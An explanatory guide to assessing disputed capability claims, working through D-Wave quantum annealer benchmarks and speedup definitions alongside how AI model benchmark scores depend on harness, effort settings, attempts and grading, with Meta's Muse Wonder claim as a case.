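# How to judge disputed capability claims from makers of quantum computers and AI models

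## Vendor claims, benchmarks and quantum annealing

A capability claim is a statement that a computing system can do some task, or can do it better, faster or more cheaply than something else. Companies that build quantum computers and AI models (vendors) often make such claims, usually by citing a result on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A vendor gains if people believe its claim, but that alone is no reason to think the claim false. However, the vendor often also chooses the test problems, the settings, who gets access, and the baseline (the rival machine, program or person it compares its system against), while outsiders see only the result.

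How well outsiders can check a claim depends on their access. *Test-driving qubits* (2017), a review by researchers who had spent years testing quantum hardware, warns of a hypothetical company that discovers a very fast ordinary algorithm and markets it as a quantum one. Customers could submit problems and collect answers but never look inside, so they would measure a real advantage and draw the wrong conclusion about its source. In AI, outside organisations rerun some benchmarks after a model's release, but according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, their results are not the ones the wider community cites most.

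Vendors' numbers can still match independent results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared AI labs' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It found no significant differences for a curated set of top models. Blanket distrust is therefore a poor guide, and judging a claim takes some knowledge of what the system does and how the number was produced.

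One well-documented dispute concerns D-Wave, which builds quantum annealers. Its first commercial machine was installed at the University of Southern California in 2011. Quantum annealers seek low-energy states of a network of interacting qubits (quantum bits) by slowly weakening a field that drives quantum fluctuations. Which states count as low-energy depends on a problem from the physics of magnets.

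### The Ising problem

The Ising problem has N variables, or spins, each of which is either +1 or −1. A number J, the coupling, links certain pairs of spins, and each spin may also have a local field h that favours one of its two values. Every assignment of values then has an energy:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ hᵢ sᵢ

The task is to find the assignment with the lowest energy, the ground state. With these signs, a positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they differ. (D-Wave's own documentation uses the opposite sign, which changes nothing of substance.)

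A small example has three spins and no local fields. The couplings between spins 1 and 2 and between spins 2 and 3 are +1, and the coupling between spins 1 and 3 is −1, so the energy is −s₁s₂ − s₂s₃ + s₁s₃. Reversing all three spins leaves every product unchanged, so it is enough to list the four of the eight assignments that have s₁ = +1.

| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Energy | Couplings left unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
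| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1–3 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2–3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1–2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | all three |

An assignment that satisfied every coupling would have an energy of −3, but none exists, because if spin 1 agrees with spin 2 and spin 2 agrees with spin 3, then spins 1 and 3 cannot differ as their coupling requires. Physicists call such a loop frustrated. The lowest possible energy is −1, and six of the eight assignments have it.

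If the couplings had different strengths, a triangle would still be easy to solve by giving up the weakest one. This rule fails in a large network, where each coupling belongs to many loops and giving one up may be right for one loop but wrong for its neighbours. A spin glass is such a network, with random and conflicting couplings.

The number of spins quoted in a claim is a poor guide to how hard the problem is unless the pattern of the couplings is also known. Each added spin doubles the number of assignments, so 500 spins have more than 10¹⁵⁰, but some much larger problems can be solved exactly. *Simulated annealing, optimization, searching for ground states* (Caracciolo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) reports exact calculations on flat square lattices of up to 10,000 spins a side, or 100 million spins, which are possible because special methods exist for two-dimensional layouts without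 local fields. In three dimensions the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of spins. The largest three-dimensional cases that Caracciolo and colleagues knew to have been solved exactly by the strongest general method had 12 × 12 × 12 spins, or 1,728.

The difficulty is also why the problem interests people outside physics. Isakov, Zintchenko and colleagues (2014) point out in *Optimised simulated annealing for Ising spin glasses* that many other hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem, can be translated into Ising form. A machine that found ground states quickly could therefore be useful for those problems as well as for studying magnets.

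### Exact solvers, heuristics and simulated annealing

An exact solver finds the ground state and proves that no assignment has lower energy. One standard method, branch-and-bound, arranges all assignments as a tree that splits at each spin into a +1 branch and a −1 branch. For each branch, the solver calculates a lower bound on the energy. If that bound is above the best energy found so far, the solver discards the branch without searching it. Once the solver has searched or discarded every branch, the best assignment found is the ground state. Discarding branches saves much work, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of spins.

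A heuristic searches in some sensible way and returns a good assignment, without proving that it is the best. Anyone can quickly calculate that assignment's energy, but nobody can tell from the run whether a lower one exists. For many users this hardly matters. Caracciolo and colleagues recall that circuit designers at IBM wanted solutions that were good enough, soon enough, to ship in products, and regarded a true optimum as a bonus.

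To measure how often a heuristic finds the right answer, a tester must know that answer. In *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014) first solved each instance (one particular set of couplings) with an exact algorithm. They then ran each heuristic at least 1,000 times per instance and counted how often it reached the energy the exact algorithm had found.

The classic heuristic for spin glasses is simulated annealing, which imitates the slow cooling of a material on an ordinary computer:

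1. Start from random spins and a high temperature T.
2. Go to a spin and calculate ΔE, the change in energy that flipping it would cause.
3. If the energy would fall or stay the same, flip the spin. If it would rise, flip the spin anyway with probability exp(−ΔE/T).
4. After each pass through all the spins, lower the temperature a little, and stop when it is close to zero.

The method depends on the uphill moves in step 3. Without them, the search would stop at the first assignment that no single flip improves, and a spin glass has a huge number of these. The algorithm accepts fewer uphill moves as the temperature falls, so the search ranges widely at first and settles later. In the triangle above, flipping the middle spin from the first row of the table raises the energy by 4. The algorithm would accept that move 37% of the time at a temperature of 4, and about three times in ten thousand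 at a temperature of 0.5.

Simulated annealing fits in ten lines of pseudocode in *Quantum-inspired Ising machine using sparsified spin connectivity* (2026), but its speed depends heavily on how the programmer implements it. Isakov and colleagues found that typical runs accept only about 15% of proposed flips. Their code therefore stores the energy change (ΔE) that flipping each spin would cause, and updates it only when that spin or a neighbour flips. Another version handles 64 copies of the network at once. They report that such changes can improve performance by orders of magnitude, and they released the code for anyone to use. A vendor's claim to be "faster than simulated annealing" is therefore vague unless the vendor names the program it was compared with.

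### What a quantum annealer does

Quantum annealing began as a variation on the same idea. In 1998, Kadowaki and Nishimori proposed in *Quantum Annealing in the Transverse Ising Model* that the temperature be replaced with a transverse field, a magnetic field at right angles to the spins' up-down direction. The field causes quantum transitions between assignments, much as heat causes random flips. They simulated networks of eight spins and found that, with identical cooling schedules, the quantum version was more likely than the thermal one to reach the ground state in almost all cases. The result was encouraging, but the networks were very small and the units of time in the two simulations were arbitrary, so it could not show that a physical machine would be faster than a conventional computer in real time.

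Each qubit in D-Wave's machines is a superconducting loop. The company's *What is Quantum Annealing?* explains that current flowing one way round the loop represents 0 and current flowing the other way represents 1. The user enters a problem by setting a bias on each qubit (the local field h) and a strength for each coupler between two qubits (the coupling J). A run starts with the transverse field strong and the problem switched off, which puts the qubits into an equal superposition of all 2ᴺ assignments. The machine then weakens the field while it brings the biases and couplings up to full strength. When the field is gone, each qubit has settled into 0 or 1, and the machine reads out the result. A run takes microseconds, and the shortest possible on the D-Wave Two, which Rønnow and colleagues tested, was 20 microseconds.

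In theory, a system that changes slowly enough and without disturbance stays in its lowest-energy state and ends in the ground state of the user's problem. In real machines, heat or too fast a run can push the system into a higher-energy state, especially when the two lowest energy levels are closest together. The settings are also imprecise. On the D-Wave Two, the actual couplings differed from the programmed ones by around 5%, so the chip sometimes had a different ground state from the problem the user had entered.

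A quantum annealer is therefore a heuristic too, so users run it many times and keep the lowest-energy result. Easy problems barely need this. D-Wave's tutorial *SAT* shows 1,000 runs on a three-variable problem, with a single wrong answer among them. But for the hardest instances at the largest sizes, Rønnow and colleagues would have needed more than the roughly 32,000 runs they made to see the ground state even once. If a single run succeeds one time in a hundred, a batch of 100 runs still misses 37% of the time. So instead of the length of one run, testers usually quote the time to solution, which is the total running time needed to find the right answer at least once with a stated probability.

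The chip's wiring is a further limit. A problem is native to a chip if a coupler joins every pair of qubits that the problem needs to couple, and each qubit has only a few couplers. D-Wave's *Topologies* gives the maximum as 6 per qubit in the older Chimera layout, 15 in Pegasus and 20 in Zephyr, the layout of the current Advantage2 machines. *Pauli-string grouping for VQE measurement reduction on a sparse-connectivity quantum annealer* (2026) reports that one Advantage2 chip had 4,577 working qubits and 41,515 working couplers in July 2026. Linking every pair of those qubits would take about 10.5 million couplers, and the chip has roughly 0.4% of that number.

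Even the three-spin triangle does not fit three qubits in the Chimera layout, because that layout has no closed loops of three. The remedy is to represent one spin with a chain of two strongly coupled qubits. Larger or denser problems need more and longer chains, which use up qubits and can fail if the qubits in a chain end a run with different values. D-Wave's *Minor Embedding* works through a problem with five fully linked variables, which takes six qubits on a Pegasus chip. Over 90% of runs gave a best answer with the default chain strength, but only about 10% did with a much weaker chain on the same problem and type of machine. A vendor who knows the machine well will choose a good chain strength and will also know which problems need no chains.

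### How an AI benchmark score comes about

AI benchmark scores also depend on several choices. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, the model receives a description of a fault in a program. It replies with requests to read files, edit them or run commands. Surrounding software carries out these requests, returns the results and controls when to retry or stop. An automatic test suite then checks the edited program, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

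The first choice is the model version, which a product name does not fully specify. The same model may come with several levels of reasoning effort, and several companies may host it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a case where a hosting company did not receive the correct effort setting for one of OpenAI's models, so all three effort levels performed the same.

A benchmark score can also depend on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, retries and time limits placed around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Six leading models of the time, all in the standard harness, scored within 4.9 points of one another. Changing the harness therefore made about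 twice as much difference as switching from the worst of the six models to the best. Zhang and colleagues object that published scores are nevertheless normally credited to the model alone. The harness matters mainly on long tasks with many steps. On GPQA, where the model just answers a question, Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings and found no statistically significant effect.

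A model's benchmark score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model in the same harness scored 6 percentage points higher on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the company lifted the limits on computing resources such as memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. It also says that outsiders can rarely tell whether they do, which seems a fairly strong admission from a vendor.

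The number of attempts matters for AI models as it does for annealers. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that succeeds half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@3 of 87.5%. An annealer's user can calculate the energy of every answer and keep the one with the lowest, but someone with three conflicting answers from an AI model may have no way to recognise the right one unless the task has automatic tests.

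Grading rules can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examines public records from SWE-bench Verified in which one harness, SWE-agent, had submitted no answer on 50 of the 500 problems. Some graders count these as failures and others leave them out. A system that solved 250 problems and left 50 unanswered would score 50% under the first rule and 55.6% under the second. Where no automatic test exists, a second AI model often does the grading, and its verdicts vary. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one configuration scored between 57.9% and 76.8% across 23 full runs of a 95-task benchmark graded this way. Part of that spread came from the model under test and part from the grader, which wrote new criteria each time. If a vendor ran such a test several times and published the best score, the figure would be accurate but misleading.

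D-Wave's machines are a useful case because outsiders have had many chances to examine them. The hardware has gone through many generations, from a chip with 108 working qubits to chips with thousands. Researchers could run test problems they chose themselves on machines at the University of Southern California, NASA's Ames centre and Los Alamos National Laboratory. They published their measurements, and in some cases their programs, and ran more tests when they disagreed with the company or with each other.

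## Writing down exactly what is claimed

Nobody can test a claim until it is clear which result would prove it wrong. "Our machine outperforms classical computers" might mean that the machine beat one program on one set of problems, or that no ordinary computer will ever match it. Evidence for the first meaning is often not evidence for the second, so it helps to write down which is meant before looking at the results.

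### Kinds of quantum speedup

For quantum machines, most claims come down to a comparison of two running times. Rønnow and colleagues write C(N) for the time a classical device takes to solve a problem of size N, and Q(N) for the time the quantum device takes. The speedup is the ratio:

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N)

A vendor that advertises a speedup may be referring to this ratio at one size or to the way it changes as N grows. Suppose an annealer is ten times slower than its rival at 100 spins, but the ratio doubles with every 50 spins added. It would overtake the rival before 300 spins, and its lead would keep growing. Another annealer might be a thousand times faster than its rival at every size, with a ratio that never changes.

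Choosing which classical algorithm to use for C(N) is harder. Rønnow and colleagues distinguish five kinds of speedup based on this choice, and refuting a claim of each kind would require a different result.

| Kind of speedup | The quantum device beats | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible classical algorithm, by mathematical proof | An error in the proof |
| Strong | The best possible classical algorithm, whether or not anyone has found it | Any classical algorithm that keeps up, even one found decades later |
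| Plain | The best classical algorithm available | An algorithm that was already available and keeps up |
| Potential | A particular classical algorithm, or a particular set of them | A fairer test in which those same algorithms keep up |
| Limited | Classical algorithms that take the same approach as the device | A classical counterpart that keeps up |

Grover's quantum search algorithm is provably faster than any classical method at finding one marked entry among N. It takes roughly √N steps instead of roughly N, so searching a million entries takes about a thousand steps. The proof assumes an oracle, a black box that reveals only whether a given entry is the right one. On a real search problem, a classical program might still be faster if it exploits how the entries are arranged, and this would not contradict the proof.

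A strong speedup is very hard to establish. Shor's quantum algorithm factors a number in time that grows only polynomially with its number of digits. Every known classical algorithm scales much worse, but nobody has proved that a fast one cannot exist. A vendor who claims a strong speedup without such a proof is predicting that nobody will find a classical algorithm that matches the quantum one.

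"Quantum speedup" with no adjective usually means a speedup over the best available classical algorithm. Rønnow and colleagues note that "best available" depends on the date and on which research community you ask, so the claim needs a date. A faster classical algorithm published a year later ends the speedup but doesn't make the dated claim false.

A potential speedup is the easiest to get, because a vendor can pick a slow algorithm to beat. Rønnow and colleagues therefore ask for a genuine attempt to find the best algorithm. Still, a comparison with named programs is the only one of the first four kinds that an experiment alone can settle.

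Limited speedup means a speedup over ordinary programs that work in a similar way to the quantum machine. It is a useful test for machines like D-Wave's, where it may be unclear whether quantum effects help at all. The programs compared could include simulated annealing, or simulated quantum annealing, which imitates the fading quantum field on an ordinary computer. Beating them would suggest that quantum effects improve annealing. But no single program is the correct comparison, and a device could beat simulated annealing while losing to simulated quantum annealing.

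The claim also needs to state which problems it covers. A customer wants a machine that is faster on almost every problem, including the hardest, and failures on a sizeable share of problems would refute a claim to offer one. A physicist may be content with a device that is faster on a few problems. To refute that claim, a critic has to beat the device on those same problems.

Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, divided limited speedup further. They were responding to a Google team's report that a D-Wave machine was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on problems the team had designed. Their three refinements are:

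- Limited sequential speedup is an advantage over any algorithm that, like the annealer, steadily changes one control parameter (such as temperature) until it reaches a target. Another sequential algorithm that kept up would refute it.
- Limited nontailored speedup is an advantage over the best general-purpose optimiser, which uses no special knowledge of the problem. One general-purpose program that kept up would refute it.
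- Limited tailored speedup is an advantage over the best program that exploits the structure of these particular problems. A special-purpose program would be enough to refute it, even if it were useless for anything else.

On Google's problems, the annealer clearly beat the other sequential methods but did not beat the best general-purpose or tailored ones. The claim "about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing" could therefore be true even though "faster than classical computers" was false.

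Mandrà and colleagues consider the sequential comparison the most natural one for an annealer. They consider the tailored comparison slightly unfair because the programmer knows the structure of the problems in advance. They concede that a sequential win may be of little use if sequential algorithms are slow in general. Which comparison is fair seems to depend on who is asking. A buyer whose problems all share one structure has no reason to leave out a program that exploits it.

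### Three versions of D-Wave's claim

In March 2024, a team led by D-Wave posted a preprint, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024). The task was to simulate how networks of spins behave when the fields acting on them change quickly, which is different from finding ground states. *Science* published a revised version online on 12 March 2025 as *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2025). D-Wave issued a press release, *Beyond Classical*, the same day.

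| | King and colleagues, preprint | King and colleagues, *Science* abstract | D-Wave, press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | "Computational supremacy" | "Beyond-classical computation" | "Quantum Supremacy on Useful, Real-World Problem" |
| What fell short of the annealer | "no known approach" could match it in reasonable time | "several leading approximate methods" could not match it in reasonable time | "one of the world's most powerful classical supercomputers" |
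| What the annealer can do | Answer questions "that classical computers cannot" | Answer questions that "may remain out of reach for classical computation" | Solve problems "beyond the reach of the world's most powerful supercomputers" |
| Classical running time | "millions of years" per input, for one method | No figure | "nearly one million years" |

The claim first becomes broader within the preprint itself. King and colleagues tried two kinds of tensor network (a compressed description of a quantum state) and several neural networks. They could work out a reliable trend in the computing resources needed for only one of these methods, matrix product states. The others already failed on fairly small two-dimensional problems, except when the fields changed very fast. That is evidence for a potential speedup over the methods they tried. When King and colleagues write "no known approach",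 they claim a plain speedup, which adds the judgement that no better method was available. That judgement may have been reasonable, since they chose methods that specialists regarded as the leading ones, but it rests on a survey of the field, not a measurement.

The largest jump comes in the next sentence of the abstract, which begins with "Thus" and moves from what no known approach can do to what classical computers cannot do. This is a claim of strong speedup. As written, it covers even programs that nobody has invented yet, so no number of failed programs can establish it. A charitable reader could take "cannot" to mean "cannot at present", which fits the hope, stated at the end of the preprint, that the results will inspire new numerical techniques.

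King and colleagues narrowed their claim between the preprint and the version published in *Science*. They removed "supremacy" from the title, replaced "no known approach" with "several leading approximate methods", and added "may" to the conclusion. In the abstract, they attributed the steep growth in computational effort to matrix product states rather than to "classical approaches" in general.

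D-Wave reversed most of this in the press release. It brought back the word "supremacy" and wrote that the paper "unequivocally validates" its achievement. Its chief executive, Alan Baratz, said the work shows "without question" that its machines can solve useful problems that the most powerful supercomputers cannot. Trevor Lanting, the chief development officer, was more careful in the same release, saying "we believe" that classical computers cannot recreate the entire suite of results and inviting academics to keep probing the limits.

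The press release's figure of nearly one million years is smaller than the preprint's "millions", but the release omits the conditions behind it, including the method. In the preprint, King and colleagues estimated how long matrix product states would take on the Frontier supercomputer to match the annealer on one of the largest inputs. They extrapolated from smaller problems and generously assumed that the work would divide perfectly among Frontier's processors. Without the method, the figure looks like a property of the supercomputer alone. But running time also depends on the program, and a better program on the same machine might need only hours.

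Two further additions are easier to miss. The press release says the most complex simulation had "a level of accuracy" that Frontier would need all those years to reach. King and colleagues could check accuracy directly only on small problems, where a reference answer existed. On larger ones they relied on indirect evidence that the results followed the expected physical laws. The second addition is the word "useful". The test problems had random couplings, laid out on lattices that in most cases resemble those of real materials. The claim that a customer would gain something from the answers is separate, and a comparison of running times cannot support it.

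A testable version might read: "On 12 March 2025, no published classical program running on Frontier could match the accuracy of D-Wave's Advantage2 prototype within one month, on the largest problems in the paper." The one-month limit is arbitrary, but some number has to replace "a reasonable time frame". A suitable program invented in 2026 would not disprove this statement or the finding about matrix product states, but it would disprove the statement that classical computers cannot do the job.

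It also helps to settle beforehand how much a challenger must reproduce. King and colleagues required a rival method to match the annealer on every type of network for which reference answers existed, and to reproduce its scaling behaviour up to the largest sizes. Matching it on only some of the networks would refute a claim about those networks, but not Lanting's claim about the entire suite. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026) reports that outside researchers published a classical challenge in *Science* in May 2026.

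### What an AI claim must specify

An AI claim can rarely be reduced to one ratio, so it needs a longer list of details. Several examples below come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models and combines nine of those tests into an Intelligence Index.

- The exact model and version, including its effort setting and safeguards. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort. Names can mislead in the other direction too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards.
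- The harness. If each vendor's model runs in that vendor's own coding product, the result compares two packages and not two models.
- The number of attempts, and how they count. For Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), each model tried 161 questions about scientific images three times. The leading model was right all three times on 103 of them. Models with similar pass@3 rates differed in how consistently they succeeded, so "solves the task" could mean once in three tries or every time.
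- The compute, or at least the time and money spent. Among ten leading models in October 2026, the cost per task on the Intelligence Index ranged from $0.96 to $13.04.
- The test set, its version and the date. An earlier Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 on the index in September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta's newer Muse Wonder scored 44 in November. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index in between, so the two numbers do not show a decline.
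- The baseline and its settings. This means which rivals the vendor included, at what effort and in which harness, and whether the vendor ran them itself or copied published scores.
- Whether the public can use the system that the vendor tested. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 that scored 62 was open only to some of Meta's partners, so most outsiders could not have repeated the test.

### Meta's claim for Muse Wonder

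On 12 October 2026, Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta wrote in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that they "deliver state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks", meaning tasks in which a model acts on a user's behalf over many steps. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder's score on the Intelligence Index as 44. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model's score as 65. The 21-point gap does not refute Meta's claim about agentic tasks.

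The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder, but Meta's claim covers the whole series, including the stronger Full version. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so Meta could not have compared its models with it in October. The index also measures more than Meta claimed. Artificial Analysis gives half the weight to science and general knowledge, and the other half to coding and knowledge work, which are closer to Meta's wording.

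The different subject matter probably does not explain the whole gap. On a simple weighted average, if the two models tied on coding and knowledge work, Muse Wonder would have to trail by 42 points on everything else. It seems more likely that Muse Wonder also trails Fable 5.2 on some agent tasks. We could still infer little from that about Muse Wonder Full or the models available in October.

Whether Meta's own results put its models in the lead depends on what "lead" means. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, goes through the 14 rows of Meta's results table, which compares the two new models with three rivals that Meta selected. A Muse Wonder model comes first in seven rows. Claude Opus 5.5 comes first in six, including the Intelligence Index as it stood then, where it beat Muse Wonder Full 58 to 56. So Meta never claimed to lead on that index.

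According to the same post, Muse Wonder itself beats all three rivals in only four rows, but it is the only one of the two models that developers can use through Meta's programming interface. Muse Wonder Full, which earned most of the first places, requires a subscription to Meta's coding product, which costs at least $50 a month. One of the series' larger leads is on MemoryBench, an internal Meta test. Meta's table gives a score of 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, but the official leaderboard listed Muse Wonder Full at 53.1, only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

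The claim "At least one of our two models leads on some agent benchmarks" is therefore well supported but rather weak. Many readers will have understood something closer to "On 12 October 2026, Muse Wonder Full completed more personal and professional agent tasks than any other model the public could use." Testing that would take tasks that Meta neither chose nor trained on. Testers would have to decide in advance how to average the results across tasks, then run Muse Wonder Full and the rivals available on that date in the same harness, with the same tools, spending limit and number of attempts. If any rival led by more than the usual variation between runs, the claim would be false. Muse Wonder would need its own test, since it is the model most developers would be buying.

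The closest thing to a test of Meta's claim so far is the index that Artificial Analysis rebuilt in late October. Muse Wonder Full led one of its nine tests, a knowledge-work test called GDP.pdf. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was already on the SWE-Marathon leaderboard when Meta made its claim, led another knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase. These results count against a general lead in professional tasks. They leave the personal half of the claim largely open, because none of the nine tests appears to measure how well a model remembers a user between conversations.

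## Choosing what to compare the system against

A system can appear much faster simply because it was compared with a slow alternative. In May 2013, Catherine McGeoch of Amherst College and Cong Wang of Simon Fraser University reported that a D-Wave Two was about 3,600 times faster than CPLEX, IBM's optimisation package, on problems with 439 variables. Within three weeks, an outside programmer had posted free software that seemed to beat the machine on similar problems.

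### The 3,600-fold figure

McGeoch and Wang used 600 random Ising problems native to the chip, with between 32 and 439 spins. For each one, the D-Wave Two made 1,000 runs and kept the best answer. Two IBM researchers, Sanjeeb Dash and Jean-François Puget, re-examined the test in the Mathematical Optimization Society's *OPTIMA* (2015). They give the machine's running time as a fixed 491 milliseconds, including 201 milliseconds of set-up. CPLEX and two other programs had up to 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. None of them found a better answer than D-Wave's to any problem, and CPLEX confirmed that 585 of D-Wave's answers were optimal.

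The reported figure seems to be CPLEX's 30-minute time limit divided by D-Wave's fixed running time of 491 milliseconds, which comes to about 3,670. Neither time is how long the system needed to find its best answer.

A more serious problem is that CPLEX, as an exact solver, has to prove that its answer is optimal, which the annealer never does. In *A note on QUBO instances defined on Chimera graphs* (June 2013), Dash measured how long the proof took. With a faster set-up than McGeoch and Wang's, CPLEX took 25.6 seconds on average for the 439-spin problems. When Dash gave it the optimal answers at the start, it still took 22.8 seconds, so nearly 90% of the time went on the proof.

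Geordie Rose, D-Wave's founder, objected that CPLEX is not just an exact solver. He had a point, because it also reports good answers before it finishes. Dash and Puget ran CPLEX in the type of set-up McGeoch and Wang had used, and stopped it after ten minutes on the largest problems, long before it would have finished. By then, its best answer was optimal for about a third of these problems and within 0.3% of optimal for all of them. A fairer test would have measured how long CPLEX took to first reach a given solution quality.

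One of the other two programs, tabu search, was a heuristic and so a closer match. It repeatedly moves to the best neighbouring assignment, even if that raises the energy, and keeps a list of recent moves that it may not undo. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *D-Wave*, a blog post of May 2013, that the machine's lead over tabu search was much smaller than its lead over CPLEX, although McGeoch and Wang had not reported the exact ratio. This is hard to reconcile with the first page of their paper, where McGeoch and Wang call CPLEX the best of the three programs on the largest of these problems. *Quantum annealing*, a set of slides by Troyer, Martinis and colleagues (2013), reproduces that page.

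The same page gives clearer results for two other types of problem, on which D-Wave's hardware ran with a conventional search program. On the first type, this hybrid, tabu search and the third program all found optimal answers in about the same time. On the second, the hybrid found the best answer in 28 of 33 cases, and tabu search did so in 9. The evidence from tabu search was therefore mixed, and it came from one general-purpose library. McGeoch and Wang wrote that it would be interesting to see whether highly tuned versions could compete.

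### Three replies

Dash began with the way CPLEX had received the problem. When the spins are rewritten as variables x that equal 0 or 1, the energy contains products of pairs, xᵢxⱼ. McGeoch and Wang had used CPLEX's module for quadratic problems, which accepts such products directly. Dash replaced each product with a new variable z and four conditions:

z ≤ xᵢ, z ≤ xⱼ, z ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1, z ≥ 0

If both x's are 1, the third condition forces z to be 1. If either x is 0, one of the first two conditions and the last one together force z to be 0. So z always equals the product, but every expression is now linear. CPLEX can then add more linear conditions that tighten its lower bounds, which lets it discard branches sooner. The trick was well known and dates back to 1960.

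With this change, the same version of CPLEX solved each 439-spin problem in at most 94 seconds, and in 26 seconds on average. D-Wave's lead shrank from about 3,600-fold to about 50-fold on average, and CPLEX's time still included proving that its solutions were optimal. Some of the gain came from better settings, since CPLEX could take about ten times longer with its defaults. Dash and Puget thought it was fair to tune the settings because McGeoch and Wang had also run a pilot study to find good ones.

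The first version of Dash's rebuttal tested the wrong problems because McGeoch and Wang's paper misstated how they had drawn the random weights. These problems were far easier than the originals, and CPLEX solved 512-variable cases in under 0.2 seconds. Rose, McGeoch and Wang then supplied the original problems. Without those, the rebuttal would have wrongly suggested that CPLEX was faster than D-Wave's machine.

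Heuristics removed the rest of the lead. Dash wrote a very simple one that flips whichever spin lowers the energy most until no single flip helps, then flips a random thirtieth of the spins and starts again. It solved at least 99 of the 100 largest problems in a quarter of a second. Alex Selby, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, wrote a solver designed for the chip's layout and posted the code. His solver took about a hundredth of a second on similar problems.

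The third reply came from physicist Matthias Troyer's group at ETH Zürich. According to Aaronson, Sergei Isakov, a postdoctoral researcher there, had written simulated annealing code that was about 15 times faster than the earlier D-Wave One on that machine's native problem. Rose replied that the older chip had been "really slow" and that dedicated programs could not beat the new one, at least on certain types of problem. That was a reasonable objection to the 15-fold figure, but an updated version of Isakov's code also solved problems of the new chip's size in hundredths of a second, and Rønnow and colleagues later found no speedup when they tested a D-Wave Two.

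| Solver | Time per problem | Proves the answer optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| D-Wave Two, 1,000 runs | 0.49 seconds | No |
| CPLEX, quadratic version | Up to 1,800 seconds | Yes, if it finishes |
| CPLEX, linear version | 26 seconds on average, 94 at most | Yes |
| Dash's local search, several cores | 0.25 seconds | No |
| Isakov's simulated annealing, eight cores | About 0.02 seconds | No |
| Selby's solver, one core | About 0.01 seconds | No |

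The times come from different computers, and Selby and Isakov used problems similar but not identical to McGeoch and Wang's. Those differences could plausibly change the last two figures by a factor of a few. But one conventional program was tens of thousands of times faster than another, and the 3,600-fold lead depended on ignoring that gap.

### In defence of off-the-shelf software

McGeoch answered her critics in the comments under Aaronson's post. D-Wave had hired her as a consultant in 2012 because a prospective buyer had made benchmark tests a condition of purchase. The buyer had specified the rival programs and the general kinds of problem. Her job was to check that the tests were sound and to try them out, and she kept the right to publish the data. The tests compared D-Wave's products with software that anyone could get, she wrote, and "were never meant to be used to compare platform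 speeds". She did not find a 3,600-fold lead very impressive for a dedicated chip on a single type of problem. She added that she would have asked for a copy of Isakov's code if she had known about it.

This is a good defence of the study. A company that wants its problems solved next month may have no access to a team of physicists, so it will compare the machine with what it could buy or download instead. Troyer, one of the machine's sharpest critics, accepted this point in a column in the same issue of *OPTIMA*. He thought scientists should compare a special-purpose device with special-purpose code, but that practitioners might sensibly compare it with the best general-purpose commercial software. McGeoch and Wang had also called their results "snapshots" of particular programs on particular problems, and predicted that better solvers would appear.

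The defence does not cover how others used the result. Rose said that D-Wave had built a computer "better at something than any other option available", and many news reports treated the 3,600-fold figure as a lead over conventional computers in general. In Rønnow and colleagues' terms, the study supported a potential speedup over three named programs, but Rose claimed an unqualified one. The comparison was a poor guide even for buyers, because a buyer with a good CPLEX consultant would have used the linear version.

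### Is it fair to tune the rival?

Troyer's group spent a few months on its simulated annealing code and adapted it to the layout of D-Wave's chip. Aaronson defended this against the objection some people might raise, that it was unfair because few users would go to such trouble. He thought it reasonable to let one professor and a few postdocs spend a few months on the problem, since D-Wave had spent around $100 million and hundreds of person-years on a device for that one problem, which the company itself had defined.

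This answer seems right for a claim about what quantum hardware can do. For a buyer, the answer depends on whether the tuning can be reused. Selby's program was free to download, so the next user with a problem of that form paid nothing for the tuning. A buyer whose problems change form every week would have to pay for new tuning each time, and should count that as part of the rival's price. They would also have to pay to fit each new problem onto the annealer.

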